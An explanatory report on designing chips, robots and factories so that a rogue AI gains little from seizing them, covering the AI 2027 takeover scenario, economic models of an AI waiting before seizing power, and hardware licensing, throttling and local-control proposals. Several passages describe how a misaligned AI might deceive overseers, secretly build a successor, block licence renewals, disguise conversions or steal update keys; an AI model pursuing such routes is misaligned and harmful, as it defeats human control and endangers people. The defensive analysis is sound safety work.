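# Making Infrastructure Hard for a Rogue AI to Redirect

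## Why it matters whether AI-built capital can be redirected

Companies are building large amounts of physical capital for AI systems to run on or operate, including data centres full of specialised chips, power plants, automated factories and robots. They build it for ordinary commercial reasons, but a rogue AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and overseers did not intend and acts against their control, could try to use it for its own ends. Several researchers have proposed designing this capital to make that harder, so that a rogue AI that took over a chip, factory or robot would get little use from it, or would need so long to put it to use that people could intervene first.

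The proposal is to change the convertibility of capital, which is how quickly, cheaply and completely someone can turn it from its intended use to another. Convertibility matters most if two other defences have failed, namely alignment (giving AI systems the goals their developers intend) and control (watching and restricting systems whose goals may be wrong).

### Why an AI that needs people would let them build

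AI systems cannot yet survive without people. People operate the power plants that supply the chips and, as AI Impacts points out, manufacture replacements for the countless parts that break, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a June 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, guessed that sustaining present AI systems takes tens of millions of people.

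Suppose an AI in that position has goals that conflict with ours. It could act against people now, while they can still cut its power, or it could wait and help the economy grow. Every chip plant and robot factory people build in the meantime adds to what it might later control. For some years, then, it would benefit from the same growth they do, and its overseers would see only good service.

The best-known version of this story is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI considers an open coup in late 2027 but holds off because humans could probably still "pull the plug". Instead, it makes itself indispensable to government. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and workers follow its instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity,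 and the rest makes consumer goods and weapons. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. People get cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. By mid-2030 the AI no longer needs people and wants the land, so it kills nearly everyone with engineered pathogens.

This story is fiction written to make a forecast concrete, and its dates no longer match its publishers' forecasts. By late 2027 in the story, a company would already rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project gave mid-2028 as one contributor's median date for that milestone. The dates matter less here than the order of events. The boom comes first, and the machines built during it later carry out the betrayal.

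Economists have a formal account of why a strong party might wait. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, borrows it from the study of dictators: a ruler who expects to collect from the same subjects for many years has an "encompassing interest" in their prosperity. In the model, an AI too strong for anyone to punish either seizes everything or taxes people and leaves them enough to go on producing. Write *S* for the haul from seizing everything once, *s* for what the AI gets in each later period after a seizure, and *T* for what it gets per period from taxing. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the AI puts on the next period's gains relative to this period's. Taxing beats seizing when

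$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \delta \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}.$$

With the invented values *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the AI keeps people productive if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient enough for this, and concludes that catastrophe is not inevitable even with a misaligned and overwhelmingly powerful AI.

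The conclusion depends heavily on *s* staying low. Thompson assumes that the AI would get less per period after a seizure (*s*) than from taxation (*T*), because people who have lost everything stop producing much. But if capital is highly convertible, the AI could run the seized factories and robots without anyone's cooperation, which would raise *s*. At *s* = 35, the threshold for δ rises to about 0.92. Once *s* reaches *T*, seizing is the better choice at every δ below 1, so no amount of patience protects anyone. Thompson partly answers this with comparative advantage, arguing that even an AI that is better than people at everything has more valuable uses for its computing power than routine production, so human work stays worth having. That holds only while people produce more than is needed to support them.

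Waiting also makes sense only if the AI expects to keep its position. Thompson separately considers an AI with only a tenuous claim on human output, which gets one chance to take what it can and has no long-term stake in anyone's prosperity. A present-day model looks more like that than like a secure dictator, because its developer will replace it within months. In AI 2027, one model gets around this problem by secretly building its successor to serve the older model's interests. Without some continuity of this kind, a rogue AI might act early and clumsily, with whatever capital it could reach at the time.

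### When an AI could do without people

In January 2026 Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI population" to mark the point at which the dependence ends. Writing in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, she defined such a population as AI systems together with the chips, power supply, industry and robots that would let them keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

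For an AI population to sustain itself without humans, robots would have to maintain the power stations and data centres. To grow beyond what better software allows, the population would also have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, put up buildings for the chips and find new sources of energy. Over longer periods, it would need substitutes for materials that ran short and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks such a population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

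Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as capability, which is its most important feature for infrastructure design. An AI might be able to run a power plant through robots and still not be self-sufficient, because people had kept that work for themselves. If everyone died, the AI might not manage to build and place the robots before the grid failed. Cotra does not expect this gap between capability and deployment to last, since AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own operations. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. But people can affect the gap, because they decide which machines go into a plant and who has the authority to run them.

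A later post in Planned Obsolescence breaks the approach into steps. A sector reaches "adequacy" when removing all the humans would no longer cut its output to zero. No major sector has reached this point; in farming, for example, the tractors would stand still without people. A sector reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise output, because they contribute less than the effort and food they require. Thompson's comparative-advantage argument no longer holds at supremacy. Cotra places bare self-sufficiency well before supremacy in AI production, and expects that once AI research is automated, the remaining steps will mainly involve deploying AI in enough places and manufacturing enough robots and other actuators.

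An AI needs to be self-sufficient to keep running after all humans die, but not for every kind of takeover. Cotra grants that AI systems might gain lasting control of the world while people still did key physical jobs for them, under pressure or without knowing whom they served.

### How fast the capital might grow

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note its publisher labels as rough, describes how physical production could speed up once AI can do most of the thinking. It divides the process into three stages.

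In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems advise them in real time, reorganise their factories and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that this would produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output, by multiplying gains of about 2x from more productive workers, 3x from better-run firms and 2x from people moving from office jobs to manual ones. This stage needs no new robots, so it could start soon after AI matches people at mental work.

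In the next stage, fully autonomous robot factories, robots and other machines take over the remaining physical work, including making more robots. The factories replicate collectively, with each producing parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. Forethought tentatively puts the first doubling of the robot stock at around a year, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar doubling time for the output of a fully automated economy. The third stage, nanotechnology, is much more speculative. Very small machines would build a wide range of structures and could double in number in days or weeks, by analogy with how fast fruit flies and rats reproduce.

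Forethought remarks that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure. It also expects the early robot economy to grow faster than a calculation from scratch would suggest, because for a while people will reallocate existing capital to making robots. AI 2027 relies on the same kind of reallocation, with its robot economy cannibalising the human one. Fast growth therefore depends partly on convertible capital, and a society that made its capital hard to convert would give up some of that growth along with some of the danger.

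While people do the physical work in a factory, an AI that wants the factory to produce something else has to get the workers to make the change. In an autonomous factory, the AI only has to issue the orders. Even human workers may not realise what they are making, however, if they are following step-by-step instructions for a design generations ahead of their own knowledge.

### The four parts of convertibility

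Convertibility is closely related to asset specificity, which economists have long studied and define as how much productive value an asset loses when its owner, or a new owner, moves it to another use. For a rogue AI, convertibility involves more than lost value, and it helps to divide the question into four parts.

How easily AI-built capital can be redirected depends partly on what the machines can do. A bottling line would have to be retooled, or physically changed, to make drone parts, but a humanoid robot that can stack shelves may be able to dig a trench the same afternoon. Proposals that address this factor call for specialised machines or, at the extreme, fixed-function machines, whose physical form or unchangeable controls limit them to one task or a few. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends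 biasing robot design towards specialisation for this sort of reason.

A rogue AI could also redirect capital by taking command of it, which means gaining the power to direct a machine without physically changing it, for instance by stealing an operator's credentials or pushing out a software update. AI chips are the clearest case. A chip that trains one model can train another, so its physical form offers little protection. Proposals for chips would instead control permission to use them through hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of the chip or its housing that report or limit how someone uses it. Under offline licensing, for example, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid licence that expires. Command matters for robots and factories too, which is why advocates of specialised machines often want local control as well.

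A machine also needs electricity, spare parts, materials, maintenance and skilled workers. A captured chip factory is of little use to an AI that cannot get it serviced. Proposals that target these inputs would keep people necessary at key steps of production, so that whoever seized the machines would still need people's willing help.

The last factor is where the capital is located and who controls it. A robot plant, a power station and a data centre are easier to redirect together if they share a site and management than if they are in different countries with different owners. Proposals to disperse sites and authority address this.

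An AI generally has to overcome all four obstacles to put a plant to new use, so one firm obstacle can be enough to hold it up. An AI that takes control of a factory in an hour may still wait months for tooling. But it would face almost no obstacles in redirecting a robot that has broad abilities, accepts remote updates and can charge from a wall socket, wherever that robot is.

These four families of proposals bear on the same threat, but few of their advocates designed them to fit together, and nobody has organised them into a single programme. Much of the work on chip limits grew out of export control, the effort to keep advanced chips from rival states. Vermeer and colleagues wrote about US national security and count hostile governments, criminals and a rogue AI among the possible hijackers. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for local control and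 dispersal in a July 2025 reply to AI 2027, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of that scenario's writers, reposted the reply for discussion (Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). Multiplier's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* reports almost no work on what progress in robotics means for self-sufficiency and catastrophic risk, and lists the RAND paper as one of the few exceptions.

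### Conversion time against response time

Slowing a conversion helps only if people use the delay to stop it. Conversion time is the time from the first step towards redirecting some capital until that capital does useful work for the new purpose. Response time is the time people need to notice the conversion and stop it. A design helps only if conversion time is longer than response time.

Suppose a plant takes 8 months to convert, and people need 2 months to detect that something is wrong and another 3 to stop it. They would have 3 months to spare. If an attacker could instead redirect a fleet of general-purpose robots in a day with one software update, the same 5-month response would come too late. Even instant detection would not be enough, because stopping the fleet would still take 3 months. These numbers are invented, but Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots may be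 "a software update away" from serving an adversary.

The slow plant would also be lost if the AI disguised the conversion as routine maintenance and detection took 6 months instead of 2, because the response would then take 9 months. Better monitoring can therefore protect a plant just as slower machinery can, and concealment can cancel the benefit of either. Some delays are also too short to help. Suppose each of 100,000 robots accepted new instructions only from a technician standing next to it, and technicians could visit 4,000 robots a day. Redirecting the fleet would take 25 days instead of one, which is far too short if the response takes 5 months but long enough if it takes two weeks.

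Nuclear inspectors already use a test of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines conversion time as the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb, and uses it to decide how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, 1 to 3 months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The agency assumes that the diverter has already built the necessary facilities, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. A similar assumption seems right for AI, which could do nearly all of the planning for a conversion, and perhaps order the parts under an innocent description, before it did anything people could notice.

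Response time is the harder of the two quantities to estimate, because it depends on whether anyone wants to respond. In AI 2027, the AI has captured governments and the media well before it needs more land, and it gets permission for each expansion. Because nobody tries to stop the factories, a plant that took ten years to convert would protect people no better than the robots would.

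## The case for limits built into AI chips

AI chips are the most convertible capital that a rogue AI could take over. Once it controlled the chips a company had bought to answer customers' questions, it could use them almost immediately, with no changes to the hardware, to search other people's software for flaws or plan the refitting of a factory.

The AI itself also runs on these chips. If it captured a data centre, it could run more copies of itself and use them to capture other infrastructure, which a captured bottling line wouldn't let it do. A limit on chips would therefore also make it slower to redirect robots and factories, as long as it needed extra computing power to direct them.

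Advocates of chip limits also argue that concentrated manufacturing would make the limits easier to introduce. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms spread by copying, while chips are physical objects that depend on a few companies: Nvidia for design, TSMC for fabrication and ASML for much of the equipment. In 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than three in every million chips produced, so a requirement on them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fewer than two dozen plants made the most advanced chips that year. Robots and factory machines come from far more places. If a handful of firms adopted a feature, almost every new AI chip would have it, although Petrie and Aarne (2025),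 in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that such chips would take roughly four to eight years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI development.

An AI agent is useful only if people give it broad permission to run programs and change files, but many of the safeguards that restrain it are programs on the same machines. An AI with enough access might rewrite a monitoring program in seconds. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) argue for moving the restraint into the chip's circuits, which an AI cannot rewire by running code on the chip.

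Most of the people who developed these ideas, for export control or other purposes, had human opponents in mind. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) mainly wanted to help rival states verify one another's promises, and they treat loss of control chiefly as a danger that states might agree to avoid. Only Ma and Forzani explicitly treat the AI as a possible attacker. Engineers who expected a hostile owner with a laboratory planned for physical attacks that an AI working remotely could not carry out by itself, but they wrote much less about an attacker that runs on the chips and might deceive the people who issue permissions.

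### Licences that run out

Offline licensing has three components, which O'Gara and colleagues call the licence, the meter and the throttling action. The licence is a small file that specifies how much work a chip may do. A licensing authority signs it with a secret private key. The chip stores the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, and this key lets it check signatures but not produce them. Each licence also identifies the one chip it can unlock, and carries a serial number that must be higher than the previous licence's, so the owner cannot use it twice.

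The meter counts a chip's work as it happens, and could do so by tracking energy, data transfers or arithmetic operations. O'Gara and colleagues report an argument for counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations, because they are easy to measure, fairly hard to falsify and a good guide to the total number of operations. When the count reaches the licensed amount, the throttle cuts the chip's performance. In the scheme that Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed in 2024, as Ansari describes it, a chip drops to 1% of its computing performance when its licence runs out. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, in which customers pay for licences that unlock functions already present on a chip.

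The licensing is "offline" because the chip does not need a network connection. Its owner can collect a licence over the internet or, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests, on physical media. The scheme relies on licences expiring rather than on an "off" command because whoever holds a chip controls what information reaches it and could block the command. Petrie and colleagues conclude that withholding renewal is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely. A rogue AI that cut its data centre off from the outside world would also cut off its supply of licences.

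Licensing mainly makes it harder for a rogue AI to take command of a chip. Even an AI that controlled every program on the chip would lack permission to use it at full speed for long. Licensing also makes the chip depend on a new input, the license, which people have to keep supplying.

Suppose a rogue AI takes over 100,000 chips, and each licence covers a week of full-speed work. If the renewal dates are evenly spread, the average chip has three and a half days of full-speed work left. If the authority refuses every renewal from then on, and the chips keep running at full speed, they will all drop to 1% of that speed within a week. Together they will then do the work of 1,000 ordinary chips. The meter counts work, not days, so the AI could make its remaining allowance last longer by running the chips slowly, but it would get less done each day.

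The example assumes the authority knows at once that something is wrong. If people took three weeks to notice, the authority would renew the licences in the meantime and the limit would do nothing. Even after they noticed, the chips would keep running until their licences expired, which is an argument for short licences. But honest owners would have to renew short licences more often, and a fault at the licensing authority would stop their work sooner.

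An early version of these limits could run on existing hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes putting the licence check in firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages a chip. The chip would need to verify that its firmware is genuine, block older versions and have secure memory that retains data without power. Nvidia's H100 AI chip appears from public documents to have all three features. The paper estimates that chips with these features could support licensing within a year, but acknowledges that a physical attack could defeat the check.

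### Ten thousand switches on one chip

A firmware check sits in one place, so an attacker has one thing to break. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would spread the check across the whole chip. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would each control some minor but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data from one part of the chip to another. Each block goes through the same cycle independently:

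1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the logic it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one use only. The chip passes the nonce to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid for that nonce alone and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
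5. Every operation the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its piece of logic again.

Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, all renewing twice a day for five years, the authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences. A nonce has 128 bits, so the chance that a new one matches any nonce in those licences is about 1 in 10²⁵.

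The blocks would take up very little room. Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, the share of the chip's transistors is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{4 \times 10^{8}}{8 \times 10^{10}} = 0.5\%.$$

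Numbers like these reverse the usual position in computer security, where an attacker needs only one attack to succeed. The attacker would have to bypass blocks all over the chip without damaging the working circuits beside them, because a fault in any part would spoil the computation. Petrie wants to stop a secret, billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and regards a state with physical access to the chips as the harder case.

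If all 10,000 blocks used the same design, one mathematical breakthrough could defeat them all, so Petrie would use several designs. Some blocks would use a different kind of cryptography, and some would use none. In the simplest design without cryptography, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret binary digits, and each nonce selects 50 that the licence must contain. An AI that found a way to forge signatures would still have to get past the blocks that don't check signatures.

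This makes the chip very hard to use without permission but doesn't settle who gives that permission. Petrie mentions domestic regulators and groups of countries as candidates but treats the question as outside the paper's scope. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would send out a billion nonces at every renewal, so the authoriser would need software to answer them, and a rogue AI might find that software easier to attack than the chips.

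### Limits on which chips can work together

Developers train the largest models on clusters of more than 100,000 chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results over very fast links. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways of limiting those links. In a fixed set, the manufacturer groups chips into a pod and authorises each one to communicate at high speed only with the others in its pod. Traffic to any other chip must use a much narrower channel. The chips disable themselves if they detect that someone has connected extra chips or changed the firmware. The second, more flexible method gives every chip a cryptographic identity and limits how many others it may link to. Only a trusted authority can change that limit.

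Ansari reports one proposal to limit traffic outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second, compared with about 900 on the H100's fast links. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Sending it would take a little over two seconds over the fast link and at least 33 minutes over the slow one. Training a model this large requires many such transfers, so the limit could stretch training from weeks to years unless the trainer used a method that needs far less communication, as some existing methods do.

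Encryption could enforce either rule. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the operator first declares which chips need to send data to which others. Each chip requests permission from an outside authority and receives the public keys of its approved partners. It then makes a temporary key to encrypt its own data and sends that key, itself encrypted, only to those partners. Other chips on the network cannot read the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything on an H100's fast links would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, and special circuits could do this work.

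A fixed set leaves each chip as versatile as before but limits how many captured chips an attacker can combine. A rogue AI that gained command of thousands of small pods could run copies of itself in each one, but would struggle to use them all to train a larger successor. The protection is weakest inside a leading AI company, where the danger may be greatest. Such a company needs a very large approved group of chips for its own training, and a rogue model inside the company could use that same group.

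### A second processor that enforces the rules

Licences and fixed sets enforce rules that engineers choose when they design the chip. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would let people change the rules later. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets two requirements. Bypassing the check without destroying the device must be infeasible, even with sophisticated physical tampering, and decision-makers must be able to change what the check enforces without altering the hardware. The idea came from the researcher David Dalrymple, and Petrie and colleagues developed it in a three-part report for ARIA, a British government research funder.

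Petrie and Aarne's design adds a small computer, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect the data and instructions going in and out. In their preferred version, an "interlock", everything that enters the chip has to pass through this processor, so it can also block what it inspects. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both. One type has a fine conducting mesh in its walls, and sensors monitor the mesh's electrical properties. If someone drills through, the device erases the secret keys it needs to prove its identity to other devices. It could also destroy the AI chip with a surge of voltage from built-in capacitors. Such an enclosure is awkward to build because some AI chips give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, and the cooling has to pass through the wall.

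For example, interlocks could enforce a cap on the computation used in a training run across many chips. Whenever a chip sends out data, its interlock attaches a log of how much computation each chip has contributed so far. The receiving chip's interlock merges this log with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip to avoid counting anything twice. For a million chips, the log takes only about 30 megabytes. When the total reaches the cap, the interlocks halt the run.

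Someone could try to evade the limit by saving a partly trained model and feeding it back in as if it were new data from outside. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor either to inspect incoming data or to certify that it had existed for some minimum period, perhaps three months. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, training a model with ten times as many would mean stopping and restarting about ten times, which they estimate would take at least 30 months. Most of the mechanisms here make conversion harder by an unknown amount, but this one would let people set the delay directly and make it longer than the time they need to respond.

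FlexHEG could also limit what a chip can do. Petrie and colleagues describe rules that would let a powerful model run only on approved devices and with particular safeguards in place. They also imagine authorities signing certain workloads as safe, so that most of the chips serving customers could run little else. Such a chip would resemble a fixed-function machine, though its controls would impose the limits rather than its physical design. A rogue AI that had rewritten itself could not run the new version there. But an approved model with the wrong goals would pass every check, because the guarantee processor can check a computation but not the purpose behind it. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for flaws in a computer system, which looks the same on the chip whether someone means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

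An attacker might change any rules that people can change, so a great deal depends on who may update them. The report considers arrangements ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. In the quorum version, the processor installs an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. If five of seven signatures were required, a rogue AI that wanted to lift the limits would have to steal five keys or deceive five organisations. However, any three of the seven could block an update by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless it receives an update every three months or so. Three compromised parties could then shut down a large part of the world's computing, though they could not turn it to their own use.

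A chip whose permission had lapsed could revert to a simpler baseline ruleset, which would reduce the harm from a shutdown. Under those rules, it might still run in a small cluster or carry out workloads that authorities had permanently approved. Officials who suspected a rogue AI would also probably act sooner if doing so did not shut down every hospital and bank that relied on the same chips.

### Tying a chip to a place

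A chip can prove roughly where it is because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with a private key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. If the round trip takes time *t* and light travels at speed *c*, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}.$$

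A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a chip whose reply arrives after 4 milliseconds is within 600 kilometres of the landmark. If another landmark 1,000 kilometres away gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is also within 750 kilometres of that one, and must be where the two circles overlap. More landmarks shrink the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen landmarks would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

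The bound is reliable but loose. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and internet routes are rarely direct, so most chips are closer than the maximum distance the formula gives. An authority could get a tighter estimate by assuming a more typical speed, but then it could be fooled. Suppose it assumes 100,000 kilometres per second and treats a 10-millisecond reply as proof that a chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip with a direct private fibre line could be 1,000 kilometres away and still reply in time. An attacker gains less by delaying replies, because the authority can assume the worst about any chip that takes too long.

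The location check becomes a limit if the chip enters a restricted mode whenever it cannot confirm that it is in a permitted area, as Petrie and colleagues suggest. This would make it harder to smuggle chips to a secret data centre, which is why the idea appeals to officials who enforce export controls. The same obstacle could hinder a rogue AI with human accomplices and somewhere to hide. But an AI that took over chips remotely would not need to move them, so they would keep passing the check. At that stage, the location record might help more than the restriction, because people could use it to find which buildings to disconnect.

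### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Ma and Forzani object that existing controls rest on the assumption that the danger comes from people who should not have the chips, when it might come from a model run by its lawful owner. They also think a complete shutdown is too blunt a response to a threat that nobody can confirm. They propose slowing the chip instead, by an amount that can be adjusted in proportion to how worried people are.

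Ma and Forzani do this through the chip's memory. An AI chip constantly moves numbers between its memory and the circuits that multiply them, and it can calculate only as fast as the numbers arrive. They selected four controls. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares, and the fourth acts on shared memory, a smaller store inside each processing core. They tested the controls in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, using calculations typical of language models.

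A language model works in two phases that strain the memory differently. It first reads the prompt, handling many words at once, and then writes its answer a piece at a time. The table shows how much speed each phase lost when a control cut a resource to one-eighth of its normal level or made the delay eight times as long. It also shows how many flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit, each control needs.

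| Control | How it slows the chip | Loss when reading | Loss when writing | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | Closes part of the cache to new data | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 cache delay | Holds back each request for extra clock cycles | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 cache response rate | Spaces out the cache's replies | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access | Lets fewer sections of memory respond at once | 63% | 17% | 0 |

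The headline figure of under about 10,000 flip-flops is therefore rounded and covers only one control. All four together would need about 26,000, which is still negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. No one control works well on both phases, so a useful throttle would have to combine at least two. It would also have to adjust to the workload, because as the chip handles more pieces of text together, the delay control gradually loses its effect and the other three become effective. The change happens somewhere between 512 and 1,024 pieces.

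The throttle acts quickly. A control changes its setting in one clock cycle. Of the three controls that Ma and Forzani timed, cache size was the slowest, taking about 80,000 cycles to have its full effect. (The paper converts this to 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles per second it is closer to 57 microseconds.) The controls are also fairly selective. Six programs for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing generally slowed much less than the language models did, although the shared-memory control hurt the performance of one simulation that relies on shared memory. Turning off processing cores, the more obvious approach, slowed nearly everything.

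With an 80% loss of speed, an AI would need five days to plan a conversion it could otherwise have planned in one. It could keep up its pace by switching to a smaller, weaker model, which Ma and Forzani also count as a success. But 100,000 chips at a fifth of their speed do the work of 20,000 at full speed, compared with 1,000 under the RAND licensing scheme. The throttle's advantage is that people might be willing to use it on mere suspicion, days before they would agree to stop the chips.

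These results depend on strong assumptions. The attacker may be an AI that can run any code on the host computer and rewrite its own low-level programs, or a person in possession of the chip. Ma and Forzani assume that neither can alter the chip's circuits, that no software can see or change the throttle's settings, and that the signal that triggers the throttle is equally well protected.

The proposal to throttle AI chips does not specify when to send the signal that slows them down. A circuit on the chip might one day recognise dangerous behaviour, but that would require a much better understanding of what goes on inside AI models. Otherwise a trusted authority would have to send a signed command from outside, and an AI could try to block it. If the AI succeeded, the chip would keep running at full speed. A chip that needs a regularly renewed licence would slow down or stop if the renewal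 were blocked. Engineers could combine the two designs by making an expired licence trigger the throttle. Blocking messages would then not help the AI, but someone would still have to notice the problem before the next renewal.

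## The case for specialised machines under local control

Limits on chips could slow an AI that was planning a conversion, but they would leave the robots and factory machines that carry it out as versatile as before. Other proposals would narrow what each machine can do and make its instructions hard to change remotely. Vermeer and colleagues make a detailed case for this in robotics. Much of the engineering these proposals could draw on is older, and its developers were worried about hackers breaking a power grid or a water plant, not putting it to new use.

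### Three abilities that are riskier together

Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous manipulation (handling objects much as a hand does) and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do any intellectual task a human can). A hijacked machine with only one of these is of limited use. A delivery robot could reach an electrical substation but couldn't open the control cabinet, and a robotic hand fixed to a workbench could open the cabinet but couldn't get there. A robot with all three abilities could walk there, use tools made for people, and work out what to do if the lock had changed.

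Onboard computing also removes one of the easier ways to stop a robot. If a robot's planning runs in a distant data centre, people can cut the connection or let the licences on the data centre's chips expire. A robot that carries its own model would keep going. Vermeer and colleagues therefore expect a robot without the hardware for a large AGI model to be less useful to an attacker who has one. That protection would shrink as developers fit more capable models onto small chips, so a robot could become easier to redirect during its working life without any change to its body.

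Vermeer and colleagues use the term "impact multipliers" for abilities that increase both a robot's usefulness and its capacity for harm. They find that few restrictions, if any, would have no economic cost, and they don't propose a general ban on capable robots.

### Safety, security and law

Their framework is a pyramid with safe design at its base. A robot should work safely around people and, if it breaks down, move to a roadside or the corner of a room to wait for collection. People should also monitor the crucial points of any hazardous operation. The middle layer is security, which covers physical barriers to tampering and defences against hacking. The top layer is law and regulation, including liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and bans. One candidate for a ban is an operation that makes, assembles and delivers hazardous materials with no human involvement.

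Safe design mostly prevents accidents. It doesn't stop a robot from working for whoever has taken command of it, so the upper two layers matter more against a rogue AI. Vermeer and colleagues illustrate these layers with nine example policies, several of which concern who may instruct a robot. Narrow AI, specialised for navigation and particular tasks, would run the robot's controller. An AGI could help create that narrow AI, but only with direct human authorisation and supervision. Robots would accept wireless signals only from authorised sources, and would take software updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station.

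The charging-station rule would stop a stranger from hijacking a passing robot by radio. It would do much less against an AI that had captured the manufacturer's update server, because the stations would deliver a malicious update just as they deliver genuine ones. If every robot plugged in once a day, the AI would control the whole fleet within 24 hours. The rule would slow the AI more if someone at each site had to approve the update by turning a physical key.

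Another of the policies would work against local control. Vermeer and colleagues want every robot to have an encrypted wireless channel through which authorised people can steer it away from danger. Anyone who stole the keys to that channel could steer the robots too. A receiver that could only stop a robot would be safer, since a thief could then halt the fleet but not redirect it. People do need some such channel. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab for the safety of AI in physical machines, point out that without one, shutting down a fleet may mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and homes one at a time. But they also regard permanent network connections to robots as a security risk. Expiring licences, like those in the chip proposals, could partly avoid this dilemma, since a robot would stop by itself unless someone on site renewed its permission.

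How strict the rules should be depends on the robot's capabilities and setting. Under Vermeer and colleagues' scheme, a floor-cleaning robot would need few rules in most homes and offices, but more on a military base or near vulnerable people. It would be unwelcome in a military command centre or the Oval Office. Robots that care for the elderly might have a weak grip and a limited range of motion. A weaponised robot with general abilities and AGI would be illegal in every civilian setting.

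Rules about where robots may be used protect a sensitive site from the robots inside it. They do less to reduce the total number of machines a rogue AI could use, because a humanoid approved for housework has the same hands and legs as one approved for factory work, and can walk to a factory.

Vermeer and colleagues apply the principle of least functionality to robot design. In computer security, the principle means leaving out any function that a system doesn't need. A robot that never has to pick things up would have no arms. Other robots would have no more joints, motor strength, sensors or processing power than their tasks required, and regulators would ask manufacturers to justify each addition. The paper recommends favouring specialised robots because a hacked Roomba can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

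Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that a company might satisfy the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and that inspectors would struggle to check millions of robots. They still want governments to start while the industry is young, because designs and standards are cheaper to change before the robots are widespread.

### What makes a machine hard to redirect

A specialised machine can be easy to redirect, and a fairly versatile one can be hard. Five properties make the difference.

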